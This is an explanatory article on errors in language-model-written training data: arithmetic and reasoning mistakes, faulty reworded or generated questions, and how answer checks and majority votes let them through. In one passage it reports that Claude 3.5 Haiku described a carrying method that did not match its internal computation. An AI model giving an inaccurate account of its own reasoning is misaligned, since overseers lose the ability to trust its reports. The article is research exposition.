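# Wrong answers in training data written by language models: how they arise, pass the checks and affect fine-tuning

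## How language models are used to make training samples

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it on a huge amount of ordinary writing, then on a much smaller collection of examples, each a question or instruction with a suitable response. People used to write most of these examples, but since about 2022 developers have increasingly used language models instead, chiefly because it is cheap. In mathematics, the model usually writes a worked solution, with intermediate steps before a final answer. Some of these solutions look right but are wrong, and if a wrong solution stays in the collection, the next model learns to write solutions like it. The harm depends largely on the kind of error and on how the solutions were checked.

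A sample is one question with its response. The generator (called the "teacher" in many papers) is the model that writes the samples, and the student is the model that trains on them. The generator and the student can be the same model.

### Tokens and the training loss

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. To produce text, a program takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process (Xiao and Zhu, *Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025). With random draws, a developer who puts the same question to the same model a hundred times gets many different solutions, often some right and some wrong. A setting called temperature controls how often the program draws less probable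 tokens.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the further training on samples. Write $x$ for the question and $y_1, \ldots, y_n$ for the tokens of the response. The loss, which is the quantity that training makes smaller, is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Each response token adds minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, given the question and the earlier response tokens. With natural logarithms, a token that had probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 and a token that had probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Lowering the sum means raising the probabilities of whatever tokens the sample contains.

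The loss formula does not measure whether a response is correct. If a response contains "5 × 4 = 25", training raises the probability of 25 at that point, just as it would have raised the probability of 20. The standard method sets the loss on the question's tokens to zero. Training therefore teaches the student to reproduce errors in the response but not those in the question, which serve only as context.

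### From seed questions to a student

Papers in this literature often take their seed questions from two datasets. GSM8K has 7,473 school word problems for training and MATH has 7,500 competition problems, both with reference solutions and final answers. Toshniwal, Moshkov and colleagues (2024) describe the usual procedure in *OpenMathInstruct-1*. They gave Mixtral, an openly available model, a prompt with an instruction, five example problems with solutions, and one problem from the training set. In the basic version, they generated 128 solutions to each GSM8K problem and 224 to each MATH problem. They kept only the solutions whose final answer matched the known one.

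Generating several solutions and keeping those that pass an answer check is called rejection sampling. Using several variants of the prompt, the team kept 1.8 million problem-solution pairs after tidying their format. They fine-tuned student models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on these pairs or subsets of them. They also released 6.6 million of the wrong solutions separately, for training models that check answers.

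Rejection sampling changes which questions the student model is trained on. On about a fifth of the MATH problems, none of the 224 basic attempts reached the right answer, so those problems dropped out, while easy problems kept hundreds of solutions. To recover the hard problems, Toshniwal and colleagues put the reference solution into the prompt. This produced answer-conditioned solutions, meaning that the generator was given the correct answer. The share of problems with at least one passing solution rose considerably, but many of the new solutions were shortcuts that printed the copied answer. The team then replaced the calculated numbers in the reference solution with letters, which raised the share from 80.1% to 85.9%.

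Developers can check a generated answer by comparing it with a known answer, taking a vote among several solutions, or using a model to judge it. Some pipelines don't check answers at all. The available checks depend on where the question came from.

### New answers, reworded questions, new questions

Data augmentation means enlarging a dataset by having a model write new material from the existing data. *Balancing Cost and Effectiveness of Synthetic Data Generation Strategies for LLMs* (Chan, Pu and colleagues, 2024) sorts the methods into new answers to existing questions, reworded questions, and new questions. A problem from *MetaMath* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) can illustrate all three. James buys five 4-pound packs of beef at $5.50 per pound. How much does he pay? The dataset's answer is 110.

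| Kind | Example made from the beef problem | Trusted answer to check against |
|---|---|---|
| New answer | "One pack costs 4 × $5.50 = $22, so five packs cost $110." | Yes: 110 |
| Reworded question | "Beef is $5.50 a pound. James takes home five packs of 4 pounds each. What is his bill?" | Yes, 110, provided the rewording kept the meaning |
| New question | "James buys six 3-pound packs at $5.50 per pound and hands over $100. What is his change?" | No |

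Yu and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo solve each reworded question and kept only the questions for which its solution reached the original answer. The model correctly answered 76.30% of the reworded questions and 80.74% of the originals, and they took the small gap as a sign that rewording mostly preserves the problem.

The developers also reversed problems. In the beef problem, they hid the number of packs, gave the total of $110 and asked for the hidden number. The question is new to the student, but it still has a trusted answer because the developers know which number they hid.

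A new question has no known correct answer to check against. For *OpenMathInstruct-2*, Toshniwal, Du and colleagues (2024) had the generator, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, write 32 solutions to each new question, and treated the most common final answer as correct. Of the roughly 600,000 distinct questions in the dataset, 592,000 were new, so nearly all of its questions were given their answers this way.

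The quality of new questions also depends heavily on which model writes them. When Chan and colleagues used the weak Llama 2 7B to write new questions and a strong model to answer them, the student's accuracy was about 15% lower than with stronger question writers. Using the weak model only to reword existing questions did not significantly reduce accuracy.

### From Self-Instruct to long reasoning traces

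Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) gave the practice its present form in *SELF-INSTRUCT*. They started with a pool of 175 handwritten tasks, then repeatedly showed GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, asked it for more, and added the new ones. GPT-3 also wrote the inputs and outputs, and the team fine-tuned it on the 52,000 instructions it had generated. Their filters removed near-duplicates and malformed text but did not test whether an output was correct. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, used a stronger generator, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, to make 52,000 samples for under $500, and fine-tuned Meta's much smaller LLaMA 7B on them. MetaMath applied the approach to mathematics, where outputs could be checked against known answers, and used GPT-3.5-Turbo to generate 395,000 samples. The two OpenMathInstruct datasets used openly available generators instead, and contain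 1.8 million and 14 million problem-solution pairs. Datasets of long reasoning traces followed in 2025. These traces are the extended deliberation that a reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 writes before it answers. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) lists Sky-T1, s1K, Bespoke-Stratos and OpenThoughts among these datasets. Training a smaller student model on such traces is a form of distillation.

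The samples have become far longer, so the final answer is now a tiny part of what the student model learns to write. Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *CHIMERA* that the average solution has 101 words in MetaMathQA (the MetaMath dataset), 3,937 in OpenThoughts-114K and 11,121 in their own dataset.

CHIMERA, published in March 2026, uses no human-written answers. GPT-5 lists topics, then writes a problem and an answer for each. GPT-5 and o4-mini must both judge the problem well posed and the answer correct. A third model, Qwen3-235B, writes the reasoning trace, because GPT-5's reasoning is hidden from users. Only traces that reach GPT-5's answer are used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The result is 9,225 problems on which several models agree, though GPT-5 both wrote the problems and answers and helped check them.

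The dataset improved most benchmark scores of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, but fine-tuning the same model on OpenThoughts-114K lowered its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 81.6 to 60.5. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the difficulty of the data did not match the student model's ability. If they are right, training on model-written data can make a student worse for reasons that have little to do with wrong answers.

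Other 2026 datasets use different or weaker checks. For *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues collected 100,000 traces in which GLM-4.7 carries out software and computer tasks over many turns. Their final filter drops traces shorter than five turns but does not check whether the agent completed the task. *CoTu at EXACT 2026* (2026), a small question-answering project, is stricter. It keeps a newly written question only if a logic solver confirms its answer, then trains on traces from DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

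*OmniThoughtVis* (2026) applies distillation to reasoning about images and text, at the scale of a million samples. Individuals and small groups also publish distilled data. *SoFT* (2026) cites public collections from this year with a million traces each from GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.5, and another collection from gpt-oss-20b.

### The ways a sample can be wrong

The error may be in the question. Suppose a rewording of the beef problem drops the word "each", so that James buys five packs of beef weighing 4 pounds. On a plain reading, the bill is now $22, but solutions are still checked against the original answer of $110. A correct solution to the reworded question therefore fails the check, while one that reaches $110 passes and is kept with the wrong question.

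In other samples, the question is sound but the final answer is wrong. Comparing the answer with a known correct one catches the error, while a majority vote among the generator's attempts catches it only if most of them are correct.

A solution can also reach the right answer by wrong steps, as when two mistakes cancel in "Five packs of 4 pounds make 22 pounds, and 22 × 5 = 110." Toshniwal and colleagues left such solutions in OpenMathInstruct-1, judging them rare and hard to filter out.

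Outside mathematics, the typical error is a false factual claim. Taori and colleagues show their finished student model naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which it was until 1974; the capital is now Dodoma. A model that generates training samples can make the same kind of error, and a checker then has no calculation to repeat and often no stored answer to compare with the claim.

The effect of a mistake in a worked solution depends on whether later steps use it. In "5 × 4 = 25 pounds, and 20 × 5.50 = 110", the 25 is a local error because the next step uses the correct 20, and the final answer is still right. In "5 × 4 = 25 pounds, and 25 × 5.50 = 137.50", it is a propagating error because the next step uses the 25. *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data* (2024) similarly distinguishes static, local noise from dynamic, more global noise, and finds that dynamic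 noise is much more destructive in fine-tuning. Checking the final answer against a known one will usually catch a propagating error but miss a local one.

Errors also differ in origin. The generator makes a natural error while trying to answer correctly. Yu and colleagues print an attempt at the reversed beef problem that gives the weight of the packs as 4x pounds "because 4*5.5 = 22" and ends at 27 packs instead of 5. An injected error is one that somebody adds on purpose, for instance by running a program that changes the 20 in a correct solution to 25, or by asking a model for a wrong answer.

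Whether an error is natural or injected depends on how it arose, regardless of why it is in the training set. In one experiment for OpenMathInstruct-2, Toshniwal and colleagues shuffled solutions among questions, which is injection. In another, they put back wrong solutions that the answer check had removed. Those errors are natural, even though the researchers put them back deliberately. Experimenters can set the amount and type of injected errors exactly, but a digit that a program changed at random may look quite unlike a generator's errors in interpreting a problem.

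## How a model writes a plausible but wrong solution

After a generator writes "5 × 4 =", the program that runs it picks the next token as it would after any other text, without calculating the product. If the model gives 20 a probability of 0.97 and 25 a probability of 0.01, random sampling will produce "5 × 4 = 25" in about one solution in a hundred, and the sentence around it will read as smoothly as in the others. The wording is easy to predict because thousands of solutions in the training text share it, but the digits change from problem to problem, so the model has to work them out.

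A language model adds numbers as part of the calculation that produces its next-token probabilities. This calculation runs through a stack of layers, each of which takes a long list of numbers for every token (the activations), changes it and passes it on. Within the layers, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and MLPs, which consist of thousands of units called neurons, transform each token's activations separately. Any method of addition in these layers came from training on text, not from a programmer. Researchers look for such methods by reading the activations and by altering them to see how the answer changes.

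### Several partial sums at once

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path approximates the sum, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95. When researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its output described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which does not match what its layers did. An error in the approximate path would give 85 or 105, with the last digit still right, while an error in the last-digit path would give something like 94 or 96.

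In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a more finely divided method in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The model represents a number by its remainders after division by several numbers, including 2, 5, 10 and 100, with each remainder a position on a separate circle. Goodfire, the company behind much of the work, gives the example of 17 in its plain-language account, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. The positions of 17 on those four circles are 1, 2, 7 and 17. To add 6 and 8, a set of 28 neurons in layer 18 computes each remainder of the sum separately. The remainders are 0 for 2, 4 for 5 and 4 for 10, and together with those from the larger circles they identify the sum as 14. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, had already found numbers arranged on a helix in three mid-sized models, and proposed that the models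 add by combining two helices.

On the circle for 100, the numbers 16, 17 and 18 lie very close together. Goodfire's researchers think the small circles help distinguish such close numbers. If so, a fault in the small circles would turn 14 into 13 or 15, and a fault in the large ones would turn it into 4 or 24. Feucht and colleagues saw a related error when they copied the activations for "six months after August" into an ordinary addition prompt. The model answered 14, as they expected, but sometimes it answered 114.

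Their month questions also show that a model can add correctly and still answer wrongly. Llama finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 and converting 14 into February. It got some questions wrong, such as the month twenty months after October. When the team copied the activations from these questions into an addition prompt, the model gave the right sum (30 in this example) in 63% of trials. In those cases, the model had gone wrong in converting the sum to a month. The account is still incomplete, since the researchers had to strengthen the circles tenfold to steer the model's answers.

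Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, describe arithmetic in four models as a "bag of heuristics". Their running example is 226 − 68 = 158 in Llama3-8B, which treats every number up to 1,000 as a single token. One neuron activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an operand within a certain range, and each slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit. The model gives the correct answer, 158, because these increases add up to the most for that number. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

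With such a mechanism, a model that lacks information about the last digit could answer 157 or 162 instead of 158, since both lie in the right range. These wrong answers are illustrative, because the team traced the neurons on problems that the model got right. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that models also have separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits. A fault in the tens circuit would change 158 to 148 or 178, for example, leaving the other digits correct.

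### Carries and the splitting of numbers

People add from right to left, so they know each carry by the time they need it. A language model writes the leftmost digit first and has to settle it before it has written the columns that carry into it. Take 123 + 392 + 136 = 651. The hundreds column adds up to 5, the tens column to 14 and the units column to 11. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, define a "carry potential" for each position, which for the hundreds is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51. The carry is the whole-number part, 1, so the first digit is 5 + 1 = 6. In general, if $r_j$ is the sum of the column $j$ places to the right,

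$$\Phi = \sum_{j} \frac{r_j}{10^j}, \qquad \text{carry} = \lfloor \Phi \rfloor$$

Wen and colleagues propose that the model represents $\Phi$ as a continuous quantity with some random noise, then rounds it down. At 1.51, a little noise doesn't change the rounded value. But if the last number is 184 instead of 136, the tens digits add up to 19 and the units digits to 9, so $\Phi$ is 1.99. The true sum is 699, but noise that pushes $\Phi$ past 2 makes the first digit 7, and the answer becomes 799 if the other digits are correct.

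The chance of such an error depends on $\delta$, the fractional part of $\Phi$, and on $\sigma$, the size of the noise:

$$P(\text{error}) = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $Q(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. The team tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and estimated $\sigma$ at about 0.05. With that value, the formula gives a chance of error of about 42% at 1.99 and practically zero at 1.51. The observed off-by-one errors followed the curve fairly closely ($R^2 = 0.80$) and clustered near whole numbers.

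A model that gets an answer wrong often contains the information it needed to get it right. Wen and colleagues trained small classifiers to read the column sum and the carry potential from the last layer, and overrode the model's digit when it did not fit those values. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.26% to 89.56%. In a variant of the test, supplying the true carry raised the share to 96.0%, while supplying the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%, so the carry was the main weakness.

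Larger models make the same kind of mistake. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Many errors were "close carries", in which the model carried a 1 from a column that added up to 9 or failed to carry from one that added up to 10. The first error puts the answer to 10 + 19 (29) in the thirties, and the second puts the answer to 11 + 19 (30) in the twenties.

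The other common error was misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one were shifted sideways. For example, the correct sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006. Close carries and misalignment together account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude's errors were mostly carries, and those of the other two models were mostly misalignments.

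Misalignment depends partly on how the model's tokenizer splits numbers. GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, which leaves no short token at the end. Claude Opus 4.1, which appears to group digits the same way, typically shifted misaligned numbers by three places. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which appears to give each digit its own token, typically shifted them by one. Even so, the models with single-digit tokens misaligned numbers more often overall than those that group digits.

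School word problems seldom require sums this long, so the error rates are weak evidence of how often a strong generator makes a mistake in a training sample. The close carry matters more because it can happen in a two-digit sum and leaves an answer that looks reasonable.

### Multiplication

Multiplication does not fit the account of noisy carries. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (*Close enough?*, 2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems. For Qwen3.5-2B on products of two-digit numbers, the best noise curve fit worse than a flat line ($R^2 = -1.74$). One likely reason is that long multiplication adds several partial products. The carry potential reaches 17 in 99 × 99 but stays below 3 in a sum of three numbers.

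Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% of the multiplication problems right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When the tens digit was wrong, its parity (odd or even) was still right 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% for random wrong digits. For 47 × 86 = 4,042, a typical error of this kind would be 4,022 or 4,062. In the highest columns of the longest products, most wrong digits were off by one, so 347 × 286 = 99,242 might become 89,242.

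Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself. That would fit the separate circle for division by 2 in Llama-3.1-8B. But the smaller Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma 4 E2B did not show the effect. Both got fewer than 30% of the products right, and their errors may have been too close to guesses for any pattern to appear.

### Six kinds of reasoning error

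A solution can also be wrong when every calculation in it is correct, because it calculates the wrong thing. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) collected 601 solutions with wrong final answers that OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, gave to GSM8K's test problems. They defined six types of error after reading thirty of the solutions, and two of the researchers then sorted all 601 by hand. They found at least one of the six types in 93.51% of the solutions.

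The team's worked example is a problem about a school class. Two-thirds of the students have brown eyes, and half of those with brown eyes have black hair. Six students have both. How many students are in the class? The correct solution has two steps: 6 × 2 = 12 students have brown eyes, and 12 × 3/2 = 18 are in the class. To plant errors in training data, the team wrote a program that makes each kind of error and recalculates the later steps.

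| Error | Change | Resulting solution |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | The result 12 becomes 10.41722 | 6 × 2 = 10.41722, then 10.41722 × 3/2 = 15.626 |
| Invented number | An 8 from nowhere replaces the 6 | 8 × 2 = 16, then 16 × 3/2 = 24 |
| Wrong operator | Multiplication replaces division | 6 × 2 = 12, then 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 |
| Wrong operand | An earlier 2 replaces the 12 | 6 × 2 = 12, then 2 × 3/2 = 3 |
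| Added step | An extra × 6 appears | 6 × 2 × 6 = 72, then 72 × 3/2 = 108 |
| Forgotten step | The division by 2 disappears | 6 × 2 = 12, then 12 × 3 = 36 |

Only the solution with the calculation error contains a false equation. The arithmetic in the other five is correct, but an equation doesn't match the question. For example, if 12 students make up two-thirds of a class, 12 × 3 does not give the size of the class.

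The wrong answers also vary in plausibility. A class of 24 looks as sensible as a class of 18, but a class of 3 is impossible when six of its students have brown eyes and black hair, and so is a class of 15.626. The odd decimals arise because the program multiplies the correct result by a random factor. The researchers fitted the sizes of these factors to the model's own calculation errors, and the fit implies that about half of those errors were off by less than 4%. Natural calculation errors thus tend to be close to the right value, much as in Bolton and colleagues' multiplication tests.

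The list covers only errors made by a one-billion-parameter model, early in its training, on problems for schoolchildren. A generator can also solve the wrong problem because the question itself is faulty, and none of the six types covers this.

Models make other kinds of errors on harder material. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) used another language model to sort a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's errors on physics problems into factual, mathematical, logical and coding errors. In one mathematical error, the reasoning model expanded $(2x-1)^2$ as $x^2-2x+1$ instead of $4x^2-4x+1$. In one logical error, it derived that a quantity grows as $z^2$ and then concluded that it falls as $z^{-2}$. In one coding error, it correctly found a coefficient of 1/4 but wrote 1/3 in the program.

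### How errors add up over many steps

A long solution offers more chances to go wrong. Suppose that each step is wrong with probability $e$, whatever happened in the other steps. A single step is then right with probability $1-e$. Because the steps are independent, their probabilities multiply, and all $n$ steps are right with probability $(1-e)^n$. The chance of at least one error is therefore

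$$P(\text{at least one error}) = 1-(1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of 2% per step, about 18% of 10-step solutions would contain at least one error, rising to about 45% for 30 steps and 98% for 200. To keep 90% of 30-step solutions free of errors, a model would need an error rate of about 0.35% per step.

When a model adds long numbers, its errors on carries are nearly independent of each other. Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries and counted how many each model got right before its first error. The counts were often near what would be expected if every close carry had the same independent chance of error, most clearly for Gemma 3 27B. However, several models got the last close carry wrong less often. Independence makes sense here because the model can still see the digits of the question, and a wrong digit in one column need not affect the next.

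A model's error rate varies with the question. If it made an error in 2% of steps on every question, a 30-step solution would have a 45% chance of containing at least one. If it instead made no errors on the easy half of the questions and made errors in 4% of steps on the hard half, the average would still be 2% per step, but the chance across all questions would fall to 35%. All the errors would be in solutions to the hard questions, however many solutions the developer generated for the easy ones.

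The formula also leaves out self-correction. If a model immediately corrects half of its errors, the rate of lasting errors drops from 2% to 1% per step, and the chance of at least one lasting error in 30 steps drops from 45% to 26%. Without such correction, a model with even a modest error rate would hardly ever complete a trace of several thousand words correctly.

A model usually builds on an error it has not corrected. After it writes "5 × 4 = 25", the most likely continuation usually uses 25, because most solutions in the training text use their own earlier results. Misra and colleagues found that errors early in a solution typically carried through to the end.

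### Correcting a mistake and building on it

Reasoning models often write phrases such as "Wait, no" and "Let me recalculate". Woodward and colleagues counted these phrases in 8,000 solutions by their physics model before any further training. Solutions with a correct final answer had 12.9 on average, and incorrect ones had 31.4. The incorrect solutions were also longer, at 9,406 tokens against 3,594, so both groups had between three and four of these phrases per thousand tokens. Having many of them doesn't make a solution more trustworthy, and may only mean that the problem was hard.

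The pattern changed after reinforcement learning, which rewards solutions that reach the right answer. Correct solutions then had 20.6 such phrases and incorrect ones had 27.7. The researchers take this as a sign that more of the corrections had become productive.

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can recover from a mistake. They trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the training solutions contained planted errors. In one, a false carry changed the sum of 9872 and 86380 from 96252 to 106252. Each error was followed by the line "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. The loss left out the false step so that the models would learn only to flag and repair it.

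For the test, the researchers cut solutions off just after their first error and let the models continue. Some errors were planted, and others were natural errors made by a copy of the same model that had trained only on correct solutions. The Qwen model corrected 99% of the planted errors in multiplication but only 40% of the natural ones. When it failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the same wrong step a quarter of the time. On Sudoku, it flagged 94% of the planted errors and 8% of the natural ones.

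A likely explanation for the gap is that when a model redoes a step, the same calculation tends to give the same answer. The model therefore tends to repeat a natural error, while a planted error contradicts the result that its layers would have produced at that point. Unfamiliarity with the planted errors does not explain the gap, because the program that planted them could reproduce at least 95% of the models' natural multiplication errors exactly.

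These models were very small, and the test shows only that this form of training doesn't teach them to correct their own errors. The result is still relevant to worked solutions in general, because a line presented as a check may only repeat the error.

### Temperature, difficulty and missing knowledge

Some errors come from an unlucky draw and others from a model whose most probable token is wrong. Temperature affects the two differently. At temperature $T$, the program replaces each probability $p_i$ by

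$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose that only two tokens are possible and that the right one has probability 0.9 at $T=1$. The chance of an error is then 10%. It falls to about 1% at $T=0.5$ and rises to 25% at $T=2$. If the right token instead has probability 0.4 at $T=1$, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the chance of an error from 60% to 69%. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most probable token, so an error is certain.

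The evidence from arithmetic points mostly to errors in which the model gives a wrong token the highest probability. Bolton and colleagues always took the most probable token, and Qwen3.5-2B still got over 40% of the products wrong. Wu and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1.0. Lowering the temperature can therefore remove occasional errors that come from sampling less probable tokens, but errors that are the model's most probable output will recur across attempts.

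A problem can be difficult because the work is long or because it needs advanced knowledge, and the physics problems of Woodward and colleagues partly separate the two. On their easy set, the model solved 48.7% of the problems on postgraduate topics but only 33.0% of those on advanced undergraduate topics. Length mattered more than the level of the topic. Accuracy fell from 39.4% on the easy set, where the average reference solution was 2,677 characters long, to 26.7% on the medium set (3,329 characters) and 0.3% on the hard set (4,638 characters).

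The researchers conclude that the length of the reasoning limits the model more than the depth of its knowledge does. The drop on the hard set is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because those problems also gave the model less context and so required more knowledge. Gaps in knowledge caused many errors too. On the problems where training later helped most, the largest group of errors before training was factual errors, in which the researchers include misreadings and contradictions as well as false statements of fact. In one case, the model stated a false property of a standard matrix, which made the algebra that followed wrong. The wording of such statements doesn't distinguish them from correct ones.

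### What tools and further training remove

Running code prevents most pure calculation errors. Bie and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without the ability to run short Python programs. With code, its additions remained nearly perfect at lengths where every model without code often failed. The remaining errors arose when the model did not use the tool or miscopied its result. However, the tool cannot fix the other five kinds of error in the brown-eyes problem, because it would return 36 for 12 × 3 whether or not that was the right calculation to make.

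Training reduces a wider range of errors, though unevenly. Woodward and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, using ten problems where both had helped greatly. Reinforcement learning cut the number of wrong solutions in 1,000 attempts from 721 to 240, and fine-tuning cut it to 214. Serious factual errors fell from 0.55 per wrong solution to 0.28 and 0.32, respectively. Serious mathematical errors fell in total but rose from 0.50 per wrong solution to 0.64 and 0.60. The size of the gains is not typical, because the researchers chose the problems that had improved most.

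Bolton and colleagues mention that language models have now produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the flow of fluids, and that commercial systems often hand large calculations to a tool. Current frontier models therefore probably make mistakes on school problems less often than the error rates for small models and the frontier models of 2025 suggest. Those rates are still relevant to the many datasets that developers made with older or smaller models.

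## Faulty questions and answers that do not fit them

A sample can be wrong before the generator writes any of the solution, in which case careful arithmetic cannot fix it. A well-posed question has exactly one answer that follows from its conditions. Data augmentation sometimes produces questions with several possible answers or none, and sometimes changes a question but keeps the old answer.

### Four ways to spoil a question

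Rewording can change a problem while the dataset keeps the old answer, as when the beef problem lost the word "each". In an example from *LGMT* (2026), a method for testing logical reasoning, the premise that a speaker's car has four wheels implies that the speaker owns a car. If the premise says "vehicle" instead of "car", the conclusion no longer follows, because the vehicle might be a quad bike, and the right answer changes from "yes" to "unknown". The benchmark-rewording pipeline in *The Wording Effect* (2026) therefore checks each reworded problem and discards it if the original answer no longer holds.

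A new question may leave out information needed to answer it. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, give the example of calculating how many square tiles with 60-centimetre sides are needed for a living room 6 metres long. Ten tiles fit along the length, but the total depends on the width, which is not given. A square room needs 100 tiles, and a room 3 metres wide needs 50.

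The conditions in a question can also contradict each other. For example, a question might say that a class of 20 students has 12 boys and 10 girls, and ask what fraction are girls. Dividing 10 by 20 gives 1/2, and dividing 10 by 22, the sum of boys and girls, gives 5/11. Subtracting the 12 boys from 20 leaves 8 girls, which gives 2/5. Each solution ignores one of the stated numbers and looks fine on its own.

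The fourth route is a template, a fixed text with blanks that a program fills in. A template about rectangles might combine a length of 10 cm with a perimeter of 16 cm. The usual method, applied correctly, then gives a width of −2 cm and an area of −20 cm². Incoherent templates also occur outside mathematics, for example in a dataset for a study-abroad adviser.

Developers most want questions on topics where language models are weak, and questions that a model writes on these topics are especially likely to be faulty. *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis* (2026) describes a pipeline in which Llama-3.3-70B writes math problems on such topics. Because Llama is weak on them too, the pipeline has to filter out invalid, incomplete and ambiguous problems.

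### Why generators answer anyway

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed one number from each of 582 GSM8K problems and had people confirm that the problems had become unsolvable. GPT-4o pointed out the gap and declined to answer, or asked for the number, in 46.9% of cases. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 16.5%. On 58 competition problems with a condition removed, the rates were 15.4% for GPT-4o and 3.8% for DeepSeek-R1.

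The models did much better when the fault was obvious. In another test, the team attached questions to the wrong stories, so that a story about a boy's cookies ended with a question about how many pencils "she" had. GPT-4o declined to answer 96.3% of these questions and DeepSeek-R1 84.3%. A generator is therefore more likely to object to nonsense than to a plausible problem with one number missing, but augmentation is more likely to produce the plausible problem.

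DeepSeek-R1's reasoning often identified the missing information early, but then continued with repeated readings of the question and guesses about what the user meant. Its responses averaged 3,246 tokens on the altered GSM8K problems and 1,226 on the intact ones. When a question asked for the value of *a* and gave no other information, it produced thousands of tokens and answered 2. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, declined to answer 55.7% of the altered GSM8K problems, so long reasoning doesn't have to lead to this behavior.

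Huang and colleagues gave five reasoning models 1,311 problems that lacked either a condition or the question itself. The models asked for the missing information in about a quarter of cases when the prompt contained only the problem, and in about half when it also included permission to ask. So some of the failure comes from treating every prompt as an exercise to complete.

Generation pipelines usually discourage models from objecting to a faulty question. For instance, the solver prompt in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) requires exactly one final answer in a box. A response that objects to the question has no answer to put in the box, so a program that collects final answers will normally discard it and keep the solutions in which the model made an assumption in order to answer.

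A majority vote then selects the answer that follows from the most common assumption. Suppose a generator attempts the tile problem 32 times. Twelve attempts object to the question, nine assume a square room and get 100, six assume a width of 3 metres and get 50, and five assume 4 metres and get 70. The vote selects 100, even though more attempts objected than gave that answer. Running more attempts would make this result more stable but no more likely to be correct.

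*Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) uses the solver's most common answer as the label in this way. Its filter checks for leftover template text, corrupted characters and questions of the wrong type. The filter is prompted not to solve the problem and to count doubtful cases as valid, so a neatly written question with a missing condition would pass.

Developers can require a larger majority of attempts to agree, but attempts also disagree on good questions that are hard. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that tries to separate the causes of a low success rate. If several attempts agree on an answer that differs from the reference, the reference is probably wrong. If the rejected attempts are defensible under another reading of the question, the question is ambiguous. The pipeline counts only the remaining questions as difficult.

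### Repairing the OptiMind datasets

*OptiMind* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies optimisation modelling, in which a language model turns a description of a planning problem into a program that finds the best plan. Before training, the team's experts reviewed three test sets that other researchers use for this task. They found that 50% of the problems in IndustryOR, 51% in Mamo-Complex and 41% in OptMATH needed correction or clarification. The main fault in OptMATH was missing data, which affected 48 of the 68 faulty problems. For example, one question listed the costs of assigning an aircraft to two routes and ended with "and so on". The most common fault in IndustryOR was a wrong reference answer.

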